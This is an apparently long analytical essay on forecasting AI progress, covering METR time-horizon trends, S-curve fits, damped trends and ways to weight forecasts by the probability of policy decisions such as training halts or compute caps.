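The response would also depend on how long people expected the restriction to last. In Lucas's example of a temporary income tax surcharge, households know the surcharge will end, so they cut their spending by less than a model based on permanent changes in income would predict. Similarly, a six-week pause might barely affect plans for a data centre that takes three years to build, but a pause with no end date could lead investors to cancel it.

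Lucas thought economists had a better chance of predicting responses to clear, announced rules than to a series of unexplained decisions. By that reasoning, an AI forecast could more easily account for a law with published safety thresholds than for a president who decided case by case which models companies could train.

American AI policy could change soon. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this makes major action on AI more likely, and that a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But he thinks that, at current levels of concern, a strong bill would struggle to get the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override a presidential veto.

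Companies could change their plans before Congress passes anything. If they expected a cap in 2028, they might hurry to finish their largest training runs in 2027 and order fewer chips for later years. Progress would then rise above the old trend before falling below it. A forecaster who saw only the rise might wrongly conclude that the threat of a cap had no effect.

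## When should a forecaster depart from the trend?

When a developer postpones a training run or a senator proposes a cap on computation, a forecaster has to decide whether to change a forecast based on a fitted curve. The curve leaves out such news, but researchers in other fields have tested human adjustments for decades and found that people who overrule a formula often make its forecasts worse.

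In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting things such as students' grades or whether prisoners would break parole. Either a trained person weighed up each case, or a clerk put a few facts into a formula. The formula nearly always matched or beat the expert. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) later collected 136 such studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

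Meehl also described when to overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include them, but anyone can see that this one means he won't go.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concluded that experts who may overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and would do better if they always followed it. Suppose a forecaster could adjust a date by six months after each alarming report, but only three in ten reports turn out to justify the change. Adjusting every time produces an average error of 4.2 months from this source, while never adjusting produces 1.8. Making the full adjustment every time reduces the average error only if more than half of the reports justify it.

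### Which decisions are broken legs?

A decision about AI justifies a large change to a forecast only if someone has made it or is likely to, it greatly changes the inputs to AI progress, and nobody else is ready to replace what the actor gave up. The professor's broken leg meets similar conditions, since it is certain, it keeps him at home, and he can't send somebody else to the cinema in his place.

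Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is a decisive reason to depart from the trend when forecasting when its next model will come out, but not when forecasting how good the world's best model will be, because rivals close behind Anthropic kept working. The American chip controls are a decisive reason to depart from the trend when forecasting how much computation Chinese developers will have, since nobody has supplied the missing chips. They are a much weaker reason to change a forecast of Chinese models' capability, which also depends on algorithms.

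Some decisions that end a trend are never announced. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of airspeed records, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h in 1976. Engineering limited the last engine type, but engineers could have moved on to a better one if there had been enough economic or political will to pay for it. The only sign available to a forecaster that year was the absence of a new programme. Forecasters who adjust only for known decisions will therefore miss some of the most important breaks in trends.

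### How planners adjusted sales forecasts

Companies that forecast demand for thousands of products must decide every month when to depart from the trend. A computer extends each product's past sales, and planners change the figure if they know about something like a promotion or a lost customer. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared the computer's figure, the planner's figure and actual sales for more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies.

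The adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. This is probably because a planner needs a definite reason to change a forecast by a lot, but may change it by 3% just because the number looks slightly wrong.

Downward adjustments were also much more likely to help than upward ones. Upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about their own products. One remedy is to make only part of the adjustment. Blattberg and Hoch (1990) found in several business settings that the average of a model's forecast and a manager's beat either one alone. Taking that average is the same as making half of the manager's adjustment.

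AI developers' staff may be too optimistic in the same way. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that the company's progress had sped up about twofold. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. People who hope for a slowdown may have the opposite bias and read too much into each pause.

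The comparison with sales has limits. Sales planners make thousands of forecasts and find out within weeks whether each was right, so they can learn which hunches to trust. An AI forecaster may see only a handful of comparable decisions in a career.

### Breaks and damped trends

In *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry traced most serious forecasting failures to structural breaks that shift a quantity's average level or growth rate. Smaller faults in a model, such as slightly wrong parameters, do much less damage.

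Suppose the time horizon has been growing by three doublings a year, and growth falls to one doubling a year at the start of 2027. One forecaster keeps extending the old trend line, while another starts each year's forecast from the latest measurement and adds the previous year's growth. Neither foresees the break, so both forecasts for the end of 2027 are too high by two doublings, or a factor of four. For the end of 2028, the first forecaster is too high by a factor of 16, and the second is correct.

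The second method works well only if the latest measurement is reliable. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that a forecaster who started from the central estimate could easily have been several times too high or too low. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models solved most of its tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

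The second method also fails if the change is temporary. If growth returned to three doublings in 2028, a forecaster who had just switched to one would make a forecast that was too low by a factor of four. It was hard to tell a lasting change from a temporary one when Anthropic's Mythos model did unusually well in spring 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought the result might mark an acceleration, or might reflect an exceptionally large increase in training computation that Anthropic couldn't sustain. In the second case, a forecaster should raise the curve without changing its slope.

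Both forecasters react only after the break. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011) say that a forecaster who wants to anticipate a break needs information that predicts it and a model that already connects that information to the outcome. An announced cap on computation would provide the information. A suitable model is harder to find because data from years without a cap may not show how developers would behave under one, which is the Lucas critique.

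A forecaster can allow for breaks that nobody can name in advance by damping the trend, so that growth shrinks a little with each year ahead. If growth is now b a year, and φ is a number slightly below one, the forecast for h years ahead is

current level + b × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

Gardner and McKenzie (1985) tested this on 1,001 economic and business series and found it more accurate than a straight trend, particularly at long range. This is probably because a trend is more likely to have ended the further ahead one forecasts. If a trend has probability φ of surviving each year, and growth stops when it ends, the expected growth in year h is b × φ^h. Adding up the years gives the formula above.

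With growth of three doublings a year and φ at 0.9, damping lowers a one-year forecast only slightly, from 3 doublings to 2.7. It lowers a five-year forecast from 15 doublings to about 11, so the predicted horizon is about 15 times shorter.

However, damping assumes that breaks reduce growth, and AI's measured trends have recently broken upward. A damped forecast of the time horizon made in 2023 would have been even further below the actual value than an undamped one. Damping may still be right for AI over ten years, because spending can't outgrow the economy forever, but the record so far doesn't support it over one or two years.

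### An S-curve in February 2026

Forecasters who depart from the AI trend usually predict that it will flatten. In the best-known recent attempt, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models. They found that the curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025, then eight months in the past.

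An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models on either side of that date had horizons of about one and a half hours (OpenAI's o3, in April) and 2.3 hours (GPT-5, in August). The fit therefore implied a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. If METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026 raised the ceiling as much as it raised GPT-5's horizon, the ceiling would be about five to seven hours.

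The S-curve had a much lower mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but it was chosen to minimise that error, measured in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon. An error in minutes depends almost entirely on the few newest models, because being wrong by a factor of two about a model with a nine-second horizon adds almost nothing to it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

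To explain the slowdown, they also offered a second model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. The base-model curve had its inflection in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would reach its own in June 2026. Each new technology can keep total growth looking exponential for a while, but growth stops if no further technology arrives.

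OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on the day of the preprint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) said that these releases showed the exponential was continuing, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". This conclusion was premature, because the bottom of the interval for Anthropic's model, Claude Opus 4.6, was 5 hours, which was still compatible with the S-curve on the revised tasks. The two-part model stayed close to METR's trend until July 2026, so no release in February could have refuted it.

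Later measurements are much harder to reconcile with a plateau. In May, METR put Mythos at 16 hours or more. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra had reached about a working week, according to the report that Faisal relays. The table compares that with what several forecasts would have given for Astra's release, about 13 months after GPT-5. The first three start from GPT-5's 3.5 hours on the revised tasks and use doubling times that METR published in January:

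| Basis of the forecast | Doubling time | Horizon at GPT-6 Astra's release |
|---|---|---|
| Trend since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours |
| Trend since 2023 | 131 days | 28 hours |
| Trend since 2024 | 89 days | 75 hours |
| S-curve of Ge and colleagues | – | 7 hours at most |
| Reported result | – | About 40 hours |

The reported figure is second-hand, and METR had added longer tasks by then, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of nearly six to fit the S-curve. The table also shows that a trend forecast depends on the period used. The longest trend gave a little over a third of the reported figure, and the most recent one gave nearly double it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the trend since 2023, because that period better reflects developers' use of frontier AI in research. That choice would have done best here, but one result isn't enough to make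 it a rule.

Some apparent changes in pace may come from the measure itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks which take two minutes. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed this range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so part of the speed-up in those years may have required no change in anyone's spending or methods. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

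Ge and colleagues never claimed to have a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. In their later *Position* paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, they also ask for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Astral Codex Ten groups their S-curve with the World Energy Outlook's repeated forecasts that yearly growth in solar power would level off, which it did not, and with United Nations projections that birth rates would soon stop falling. These examples were chosen to make predictions of plateaus look bad, so they show that plateaus are hard to date but not how often extrapolated trends fail.

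### Were experts too cautious or too bold?

Experts have mostly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about four measures of AI progress. In 2025 it found that the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. On one of the four, whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the specialists had put the chance at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

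People close to the data have made the same mistake. Mowshowitz reports that before investigating Anthropic, METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026. METR's estimate was far higher, and the bottom of its wider range, 1.3 times the old pace, equals Greenblatt's upper figure. Cotra, who extrapolated METR's trend, gave a working week as her 80th percentile for the end of 2026, and Astra appears to have reached it early.

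*AI 2027* made the opposite error, as Lifland and Kokotajlo showed when they graded their own predictions. For instance, they had expected coding agents to score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, but the best models that August scored about 75%. The two judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They first estimated that progress was moving at 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. An event that the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 37 months at the first pace and 32 at the second.

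The two errors are compatible because *AI 2027* assumed that AI would speed up its own development, making growth faster than exponential, rather than simply extending a trend. That assumption may still prove right. Mowshowitz considers METR's finding at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. But the evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful to its conclusions.

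What is being forecast also matters. Naam estimates that *AI 2027* overstated by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Newsroom America reports similar evidence from METR's November update, in which models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who raised every estimate because of the Institute's results would probably do well on mathematics benchmarks and badly on open-ended research.

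None of this compares experts with a formula on the same questions, as Meehl did. Extrapolation has also failed in AI, especially for abilities that systems don't yet have. Erdil describes how the economist Robin Hanson asked experts in 2012 how far AI had come in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do, by the researcher Andrew Ng, left out question answering, programming and mathematics, which had no trend to extend.

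### Does a trend need an explanation?

Sceptics object that a trend is weak evidence if nobody can say why it should continue, and the physicist David Deutsch has argued the same about science in general. Without an explanation for a statistical pattern, a forecaster can't tell when it will stop. Anthropic's revenue, for example, grew about 300-fold in three years, to a rate of about $30 billion a year in spring 2026. Six more years of that growth would take it to $2.7 quadrillion a year, some 24 times the output of the world economy. Everyone rejects this forecast because they know something about economies that isn't in the revenue data.

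Defenders of extrapolation reply that causal explanations tend to include known obstacles and leave out the ways around them. In late 2024, the known obstacle was disappointing returns from larger models, and developers got around it with reasoning methods. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* made a causal forecast that growth in time horizons, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, which still amounts to tenfold growth a year. The forecast could still come true in 2027, but anyone who had acted on it immediately would have been wrong so far.

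Chess programs show that a trend can survive when funders lose interest. Governments and companies cut AI funding sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, but the cuts are hard to see in a graph of computer chess performance. Programs got better partly because computers got faster, and people bought faster computers for many reasons besides AI. Frontier AI is less protected from funding cuts today because AI companies pay for much of the hardware it depends on.

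Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law for someone who understands nothing about a trend. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. In one common version, a trend that has lasted T years has an s / (T + s) chance of ending within the next s years. If the AI trend began in 2019, it is seven years old and has a 22% chance of ending within two years.

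The odds that a trend will change depend heavily on when it began. Astral Codex Ten's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, which for METR's horizons was October 2024. Counting from then, the chance of another change within two years is nearly half, and the change could be upward. The rule also doesn't replace knowledge of the particular case. Shares that have done best for three years don't reliably keep beating the market, and a forecaster who knows that a law takes effect in March shouldn't calculate the odds from the age of the trend.

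A causal argument is a good reason to depart from the trend if it identifies an input that will run short and explains why nothing can replace it. Epoch AI's estimate that very large data centres take years to build meets this standard fairly well for the early 2030s. The S-curve of Ge and colleagues does not, because their model assumes no further breakthrough, and they say that settling whether one will arrive requires knowledge of the field.

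### A test for reported decisions

A forecaster who reads about a new decision can ask five questions before changing anything:

1. Has the actor made the decision, or only discussed it? A statement in a prospectus counts for more than a speech.
2. Can it affect the forecast quantity before the forecast date? A cancelled data centre would hardly change a forecast for 2027.
3. Is the effect large compared with the forecast's usual error? If it isn't, the record of small sales adjustments suggests leaving the number alone.
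4. Who could take over what the actor gave up, and how soon?
5. Does the trend already include decisions of this kind? Developers delayed models and changed plans throughout the years when METR collected its data, so an ordinary delay is already part of the fitted slope.

The table applies the test to a forecast of the best AI system in the world in June 2027. The last two decisions are hypothetical:

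| Decision | Answers that matter most | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic postpones pre-training by six weeks | The effect is small, and close rivals are still working | None |
| A Senate committee approves a cap on training computation | It isn't law, and the president could veto it | None yet |
| The US government halts all frontier training for six months from January | It is in force and large, and the best developers outside it are six to 12 months behind | About six months later |

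In the second case, the forecaster should still write down what would change the answer, such as a majority large enough to override a veto. In the third, developers might keep improving their existing models or prepare larger training runs for July, so the full six months is probably an upper limit.

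## How can a forecast include both the trend and the decisions?

A forecaster who changes a forecast only when a decision is nearly certain will usually predict that the trend continues. That is reasonable for any one rumour or draft law, but several unlikely decisions can together have a substantial chance of breaking the trend. If five independent decisions each have a 7% chance of breaking it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 30%. The forecaster can account for all of them by making a separate forecast for each decision and weighting it by the decision's probability.

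### The procedure

1. State the trend and the inputs it depends on.
2. List the few decisions that could change those inputs enough to matter before the forecast date.
3. Estimate how likely each decision is and how far it would move the frontier, after allowing for rivals who would take up what the actor gave up.
4. Make a forecast for each decision, and one for the case in which none of them happens.
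5. Combine the forecasts, weighting each by its probability.
6. Write down which observations would change the weights.

Stating the inputs matters because a trend that depends only on the date gives the forecaster nowhere to enter a decision. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, avoids this problem in its revenue forecast. The leading AI company's revenue has grown steadily over time, but the group's model ties it to Epoch's capability index, with revenue rising tenfold for every 15 points. The model calculates the index from computation and research, so slower construction of data centres automatically lowers the revenue forecast.

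A forecaster listing decisions can easily count the same one twice. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began a set of AI scenarios with 25 factors and kept nine. It dropped public backlash, for example, because backlash would matter mainly by making other things more likely, such as an international safety agreement. A forecaster who gave backlash and the agreement separate branches would count much of the same slowdown twice.

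Allowing for rivals usually lowers the weight a forecast should give a decision. Suppose there is a 15% chance that most of the leading developers agree to stop for six months and, if they do, a one-in-three chance that another developer close to the front keeps working. The chance of a halt that delays the frontier by six months is then 10%, and the other 5% belongs with the trend. A pause by one developer with close rivals doesn't need its own branch.

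Such a pause can still change the probability of other decisions. Anthropic postponed its training run for safety reasons, and OpenAI has had safety problems of its own, so the postponement makes a joint halt a little more likely. If Anthropic had postponed the training because a data centre opened late, its decision would be almost no evidence of what OpenAI might do.

### A worked forecast

The probabilities and growth rates in this example are invented. The best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the forecaster wants to know what the best horizon will be in 12 months. The final column extends each branch for another year.

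| Branch | Probability | Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 60% | 4 months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Developers spend less on research compute | 25% | 8 months | 45 hours | 128 hours |
| All leading developers halt for six months | 10% | 4 months, apart from the halt | 45 hours | 362 hours |
| Progress accelerates | 5% | 3 months | 256 hours | 4,096 hours |

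The median forecast for 12 months ahead is 128 hours, the same as the trend alone would give. The geometric mean is lower. The branches have 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 4 doublings, which average about 2.5 when weighted by probability, and 16 hours doubled 2.5 times is about 92 hours. The chance that the horizon passes 100 hours is 65%, because only the first and last branches reach that length.

Decisions that might slow progress can reduce the lower end of the forecast without changing the median. In this example, the 10th percentile, the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below, drops from 128 hours to 45 once the combined probability of the two slow branches exceeds 10%. The median stays at 128 until that probability reaches 50%. A forecaster who reports only the median would therefore give the same answer whether the chance of a slowdown was zero or 45%.

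The slow end of the forecast also widens more than the fast end because developers can cut research compute much faster than they can expand it. A 25% probability of slower spending is rather high for a 12-month forecast because of the long waits for new data centres. Slower spending could slow progress within that time only if developers rented fewer chips or moved existing ones from research to customers.

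Slower spending and the halt give the same horizon after one year, but they need separate branches because progress returns to its old pace after the halt. After two years, the horizon is nearly three times as long with the halt as with slower spending. The branches must be mutually exclusive for their probabilities to add up to 100%. If developers might both spend less and halt, the forecaster should add a fifth branch, in which the horizon would reach only about 27 hours after a year.

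The example treats each branch's horizon as certain, which makes the forecast look much too precise. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that he had changed his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while his colleague Eli Lifland settled on 4.5. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, a doubling time of 5.5 months gives 73 hours after a year, and 4.5 months gives 102. A forecaster could therefore be wrong about whether the horizon reaches 100 hours because of a small error in the trend, even if nobody made any unusual decisions.

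Suppose the number of doublings in each branch has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.75, which is a factor of about 1.7 in the horizon. The forecast then becomes:

| | Trend branch only | All four branches |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 66 hours | 33 hours |
| Median | 128 hours | 96 hours |
| 90th percentile | 249 hours | 236 hours |
| Chance of passing 100 hours | 68% | 48% |

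With errors included, the decisions do lower the median by a quarter. They halve the 10th percentile but hardly change the 90th. The chance of passing 100 hours falls from about two in three to slightly less than one in two.

### Changing the weights

An observation should change the weights if it is much more likely in one branch than in the others. Suppose the largest data-centre companies might announce by March that they are cutting their spending plans. The forecaster thinks this announcement has a 60% chance if research spending is going to slow, and a 10% chance otherwise. Before March, the overall chance of the announcement is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 10%, or 22.5%.

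If the companies announce cuts, the probability of slower spending rises from 25% to 15 / 22.5, or 67%. In the simple version of the forecast, without errors in the branches, the median falls to 45 hours and the chance of passing 100 hours falls to 29%. If March passes with no announcement, the probability of slower spending drops to 13% and the chance of passing 100 hours rises to 75%. The lack of an announcement changes the forecast less because the forecaster already expected it.

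Writing these numbers down in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient observation. It also shows which observations aren't worth waiting for. If an announcement were 60% likely in every branch, the forecaster would learn nothing about the future horizon from it, however much attention it received.

Politicians' actions are probably better evidence of a coming halt than AI's achievements. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning to reassess when AI reaches certain milestones, but they warn against letting milestones trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers had designed to last for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. A forecaster who expected a 100-hour horizon to cause a halt would need a reason to think this milestone was different.

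### How far ahead the forecast looks

A forecast for next year can give most of its weight to the trend, but a forecast for the next decade usually can't. Suppose decisions that would break the trend, after allowing for replacement, have a hazard of h a year. This means that if nobody has yet made such a decision, the chance that someone makes one in the next short period is h times the length of the period in years. If h is constant, the chance of at least one such decision within t years is

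1 − e^(−ht)

With h at 0.15, the chance is 14% in one year, 53% in five and 78% in ten. It passes one half after about 4.6 years. The value of h is a guess, so the table includes a much lower and a much higher one:

| Yearly hazard | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 26% | 53% | 78% |
| 0.30 | 26% | 45% | 78% | 95% |

The effect of a break in the trend also has more time to build up in a longer forecast. Suppose growth falls from three doublings a year to one and a half. If this happens halfway through a one-year forecast, the final horizon is shorter than the extrapolated one by a factor of 1.7, but if it happens one year into a five-year forecast, the factor is 64.

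The hazard probably isn't constant, because governments are more likely to step in as AI becomes more powerful. If it started at 0.05 and rose steadily by 0.05 a year, the chance of a break would be 7% in one year, 58% in five and 95% in ten. A constant hazard of 0.15 would give a similar five-year figure but a one-year figure about twice as high. A forecaster who believes that AI progress will provoke restrictions should therefore trust the trend more for next year and less for the 2030s.

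### What forecasters do now

The AI Futures Project leaves decisions out of its forecasts. In August 2026 it said that from then on its dates would assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, for example without government action to slow it down. The group thinks this is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are. Cotra attached the same kind of condition to her 2020 report.

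The group also admitted that it had been inconsistent about slowdowns with non-technical causes. Its supporting documents had implied that its dates allowed for them, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed that there would be no slowdown.

Kokotajlo's simple forecast of when AI could replace a company's software engineers is based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. He puts the uplift at 2 in August 2026, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and thinks AI could replace the engineers at an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is about May 2028. If a slowdown stretched the doubling time to ten months from the start, the date would move to early 2030.

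The AI Futures Project's full forecast is a weighted mixture, like the worked example, but it weights three measures of progress (coding uplift, revenue and the time horizon) rather than decisions. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. That added confidence is reasonable for the conditional forecast, but all three methods assume that nobody slows AI down, so their agreement is not evidence about whether anybody will.

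To get an unconditional forecast, a reader has to account for decisions that could slow AI progress. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to replace software engineers by January 2030 if nothing slows it down. With a hazard of 0.15 per year, the chance that a slowdown starts between August 2026 and January 2030 is 40%. If slowdowns occur independently of progress, the unconditional chance ranges from 36%, if every slowdown delays the milestone past January 2030, to 60%, if none does. If slowdowns happen only in cases where AI would otherwise have reached the milestone by that date, the chance could be as low as 20%.

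Strictly, the condition had already failed by December 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both held back training. The forecasts may still be nearly right if rivals kept advancing frontier AI. The group can also now replace the condition with a specific policy more easily, because its model simulates the leading developer's training run and can estimate the effect of a law that reduced the available computation.

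CFG's scenarios include decisions but have no probabilities. CFG turned its nine factors into yes-or-no questions, such as whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, sign a binding agreement that limits AI development. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. For example, it ruled out the combination in which the American and Chinese governments are in an escalating race but AI doesn't speed up AI research, because it thought governments wouldn't compete that hard over less capable AI.

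CFG's *The future of AI* has five main scenarios with two endings each. Each main scenario has its own growth rate for the computation used in the largest training run, from 2.5-fold a year if AI reaches a plateau to 3.5-fold if it takes off. Over five years at constant rates, that computation would grow 98-fold at the lower rate and 525-fold at the higher. CFG also lowers each rate over time, most steeply in the slowest scenario, so the gap in the forecast is wider. It then adds the effects of particular events, such as a major AI accident in 2028 or an invasion of Taiwan, which both slow that growth.

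Some of CFG's branches depend more on luck than on anyone's decision. In the plateau scenario, a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles in early 2027 on a training run that uses five times as much computation as any earlier public model. In one ending, the new model is only modestly better, and investors withdraw. In the other, the gamble works, a rival matches the model within four months and releases it openly, and criminals use altered versions for cyberattacks. FrontierAI makes the same choice in both endings, so a forecaster who modelled only decisions would miss the difference. The list of branches should therefore include technical surprises.

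Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in April 2026, want forecasters to answer questions that depend on policy, such as how AI progress would change under different levels of investment or different diplomatic agreements. They argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a new law would raise or lower that chance. Sarma and colleagues also point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

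An official deciding whether to order a halt needs the separate branches rather than the combined forecast. The combined forecast in the worked example includes a 10% chance of a halt, which makes no sense for the person making that decision. An investor with no influence over the decision should use the combined forecast.

Even the separate branches can mislead the official if governments mostly act when progress is fast. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path of four doublings a year or a slow path of two, and a six-month halt would halve the year's progress. On average, the halt would prevent 1.5 doublings. Now suppose governments order a halt in 40% of the fast cases and 10% of the slow ones. Years with a halt would then average 1.8 doublings and years without one 2.8, so an official who compared the two averages would find a difference of only 1 and underestimate the effect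 of a halt by a third. She can avoid this error by asking what a halt would change if everything before it were the same.

### Objections

Many people will object that nobody knows the chance of a joint halt, so a figure of 10% only makes a guess look scientific. Forecasts of government decisions do have a mixed record. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and make acquiring computing power a high priority. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that this probably hadn't happened, although it judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace.

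However, a forecaster who leaves out the halt is also guessing, because that amounts to putting its chance at zero. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of a slowdown is 35%, a forecaster who ignores it will average 0.35, while one who overestimates it at 50% will average 0.25. A perfectly informed forecaster would average 0.23.

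In general, guessing a decision's probability beats leaving the decision out as long as the guess is less than twice the true probability. That leaves a lot of room for error when a slowdown is fairly likely, but very little when it is remote. If the true chance is 2%, any guess above 4% is worse than leaving the decision out. People who adjust forecasts tend to find too many exceptions, so forecasters should probably keep their guesses low and leave out decisions they can barely imagine anyone making.

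The actors' incentives are a reasonable starting point for guessing what they will decide. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, one participant suggested judging policy plans in a similar way, counting it against a plan if it works only when a major actor acts against its incentives. A reader objected that President Trump's tariffs and export rules seemed to follow ego or whim more than any national interest. A forecaster can accept both points by giving most of the probability to decisions that fit the actors' incentives and some to decisions that don't.

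Vivid scenarios can also distort probability estimates, because a story often seems more likely as it gains detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group's estimates averaged about three times as high, although its scenario required an invasion as well as the break in relations.

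A detailed scenario can be unlikely even when each of its steps is likely. If it needs ten events and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has an 11% chance. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. By that description, there was about a 20% chance that progress would be at least as fast as in the scenario, and a far smaller chance that events would follow its plot.

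The best protection is to define each branch by its main decision and give it a probability before anyone writes the story. The 10% for a six-month halt then covers every way such a halt could happen, so adding a summit or an accident to make the story vivid is no reason to raise it. CFG avoids false precision by giving no probabilities, but readers may supply their own, perhaps by treating its ten endings as equally likely. That would be a mistake, because CFG's reason for leaving out worlds where powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse was that misuse mattered more to policymakers, not that it thought such worlds unlikely.

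Readers often forget the condition or the uncertainty attached to a forecast. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo told a reader that the AI 2027 authors had always given a range of dates, and that their medians were later than 2027. The reader replied that many people still took 2027 as a confident prediction, and that it had become the group's "claim to fame". The year was also in the scenario's title. Astral Codex Ten explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, but that the authors kept the scenario centred on 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year and because changing it "would be annoying". In January 2026 the group published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct what it called substantial errors in news coverage, including an article in The Guardian.

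Forecasters can't prevent this entirely, but they can put the conditional and unconditional numbers in the same sentence. In the simple version of the worked example, that sentence might be "The horizon will reach 128 hours if nobody slows down, and all things considered, there is a 65% chance that it passes 100 hours." A small change in wording can easily obscure a condition. Replacing "all things considered" with "in any case", for example, would suggest that the chance is 65% even if there is a slowdown, when the 65% already includes the chance of one. A journalist who quotes only half of the sentence could still mislead readers, but would find it harder to do so by accident.

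The last objection is that nobody can check a forecast for a branch that doesn't happen. If developers never agree to a joint halt, nobody can measure whether the horizon would have reached 45 hours. But anyone can check whether the halt happened and score the 10% probability it was given, and can also score the forecast for the branch that did happen. If a forecaster made 20 such sets of forecasts on unrelated questions, the branches given a 60% probability should happen about 12 times and those given 10% about twice.

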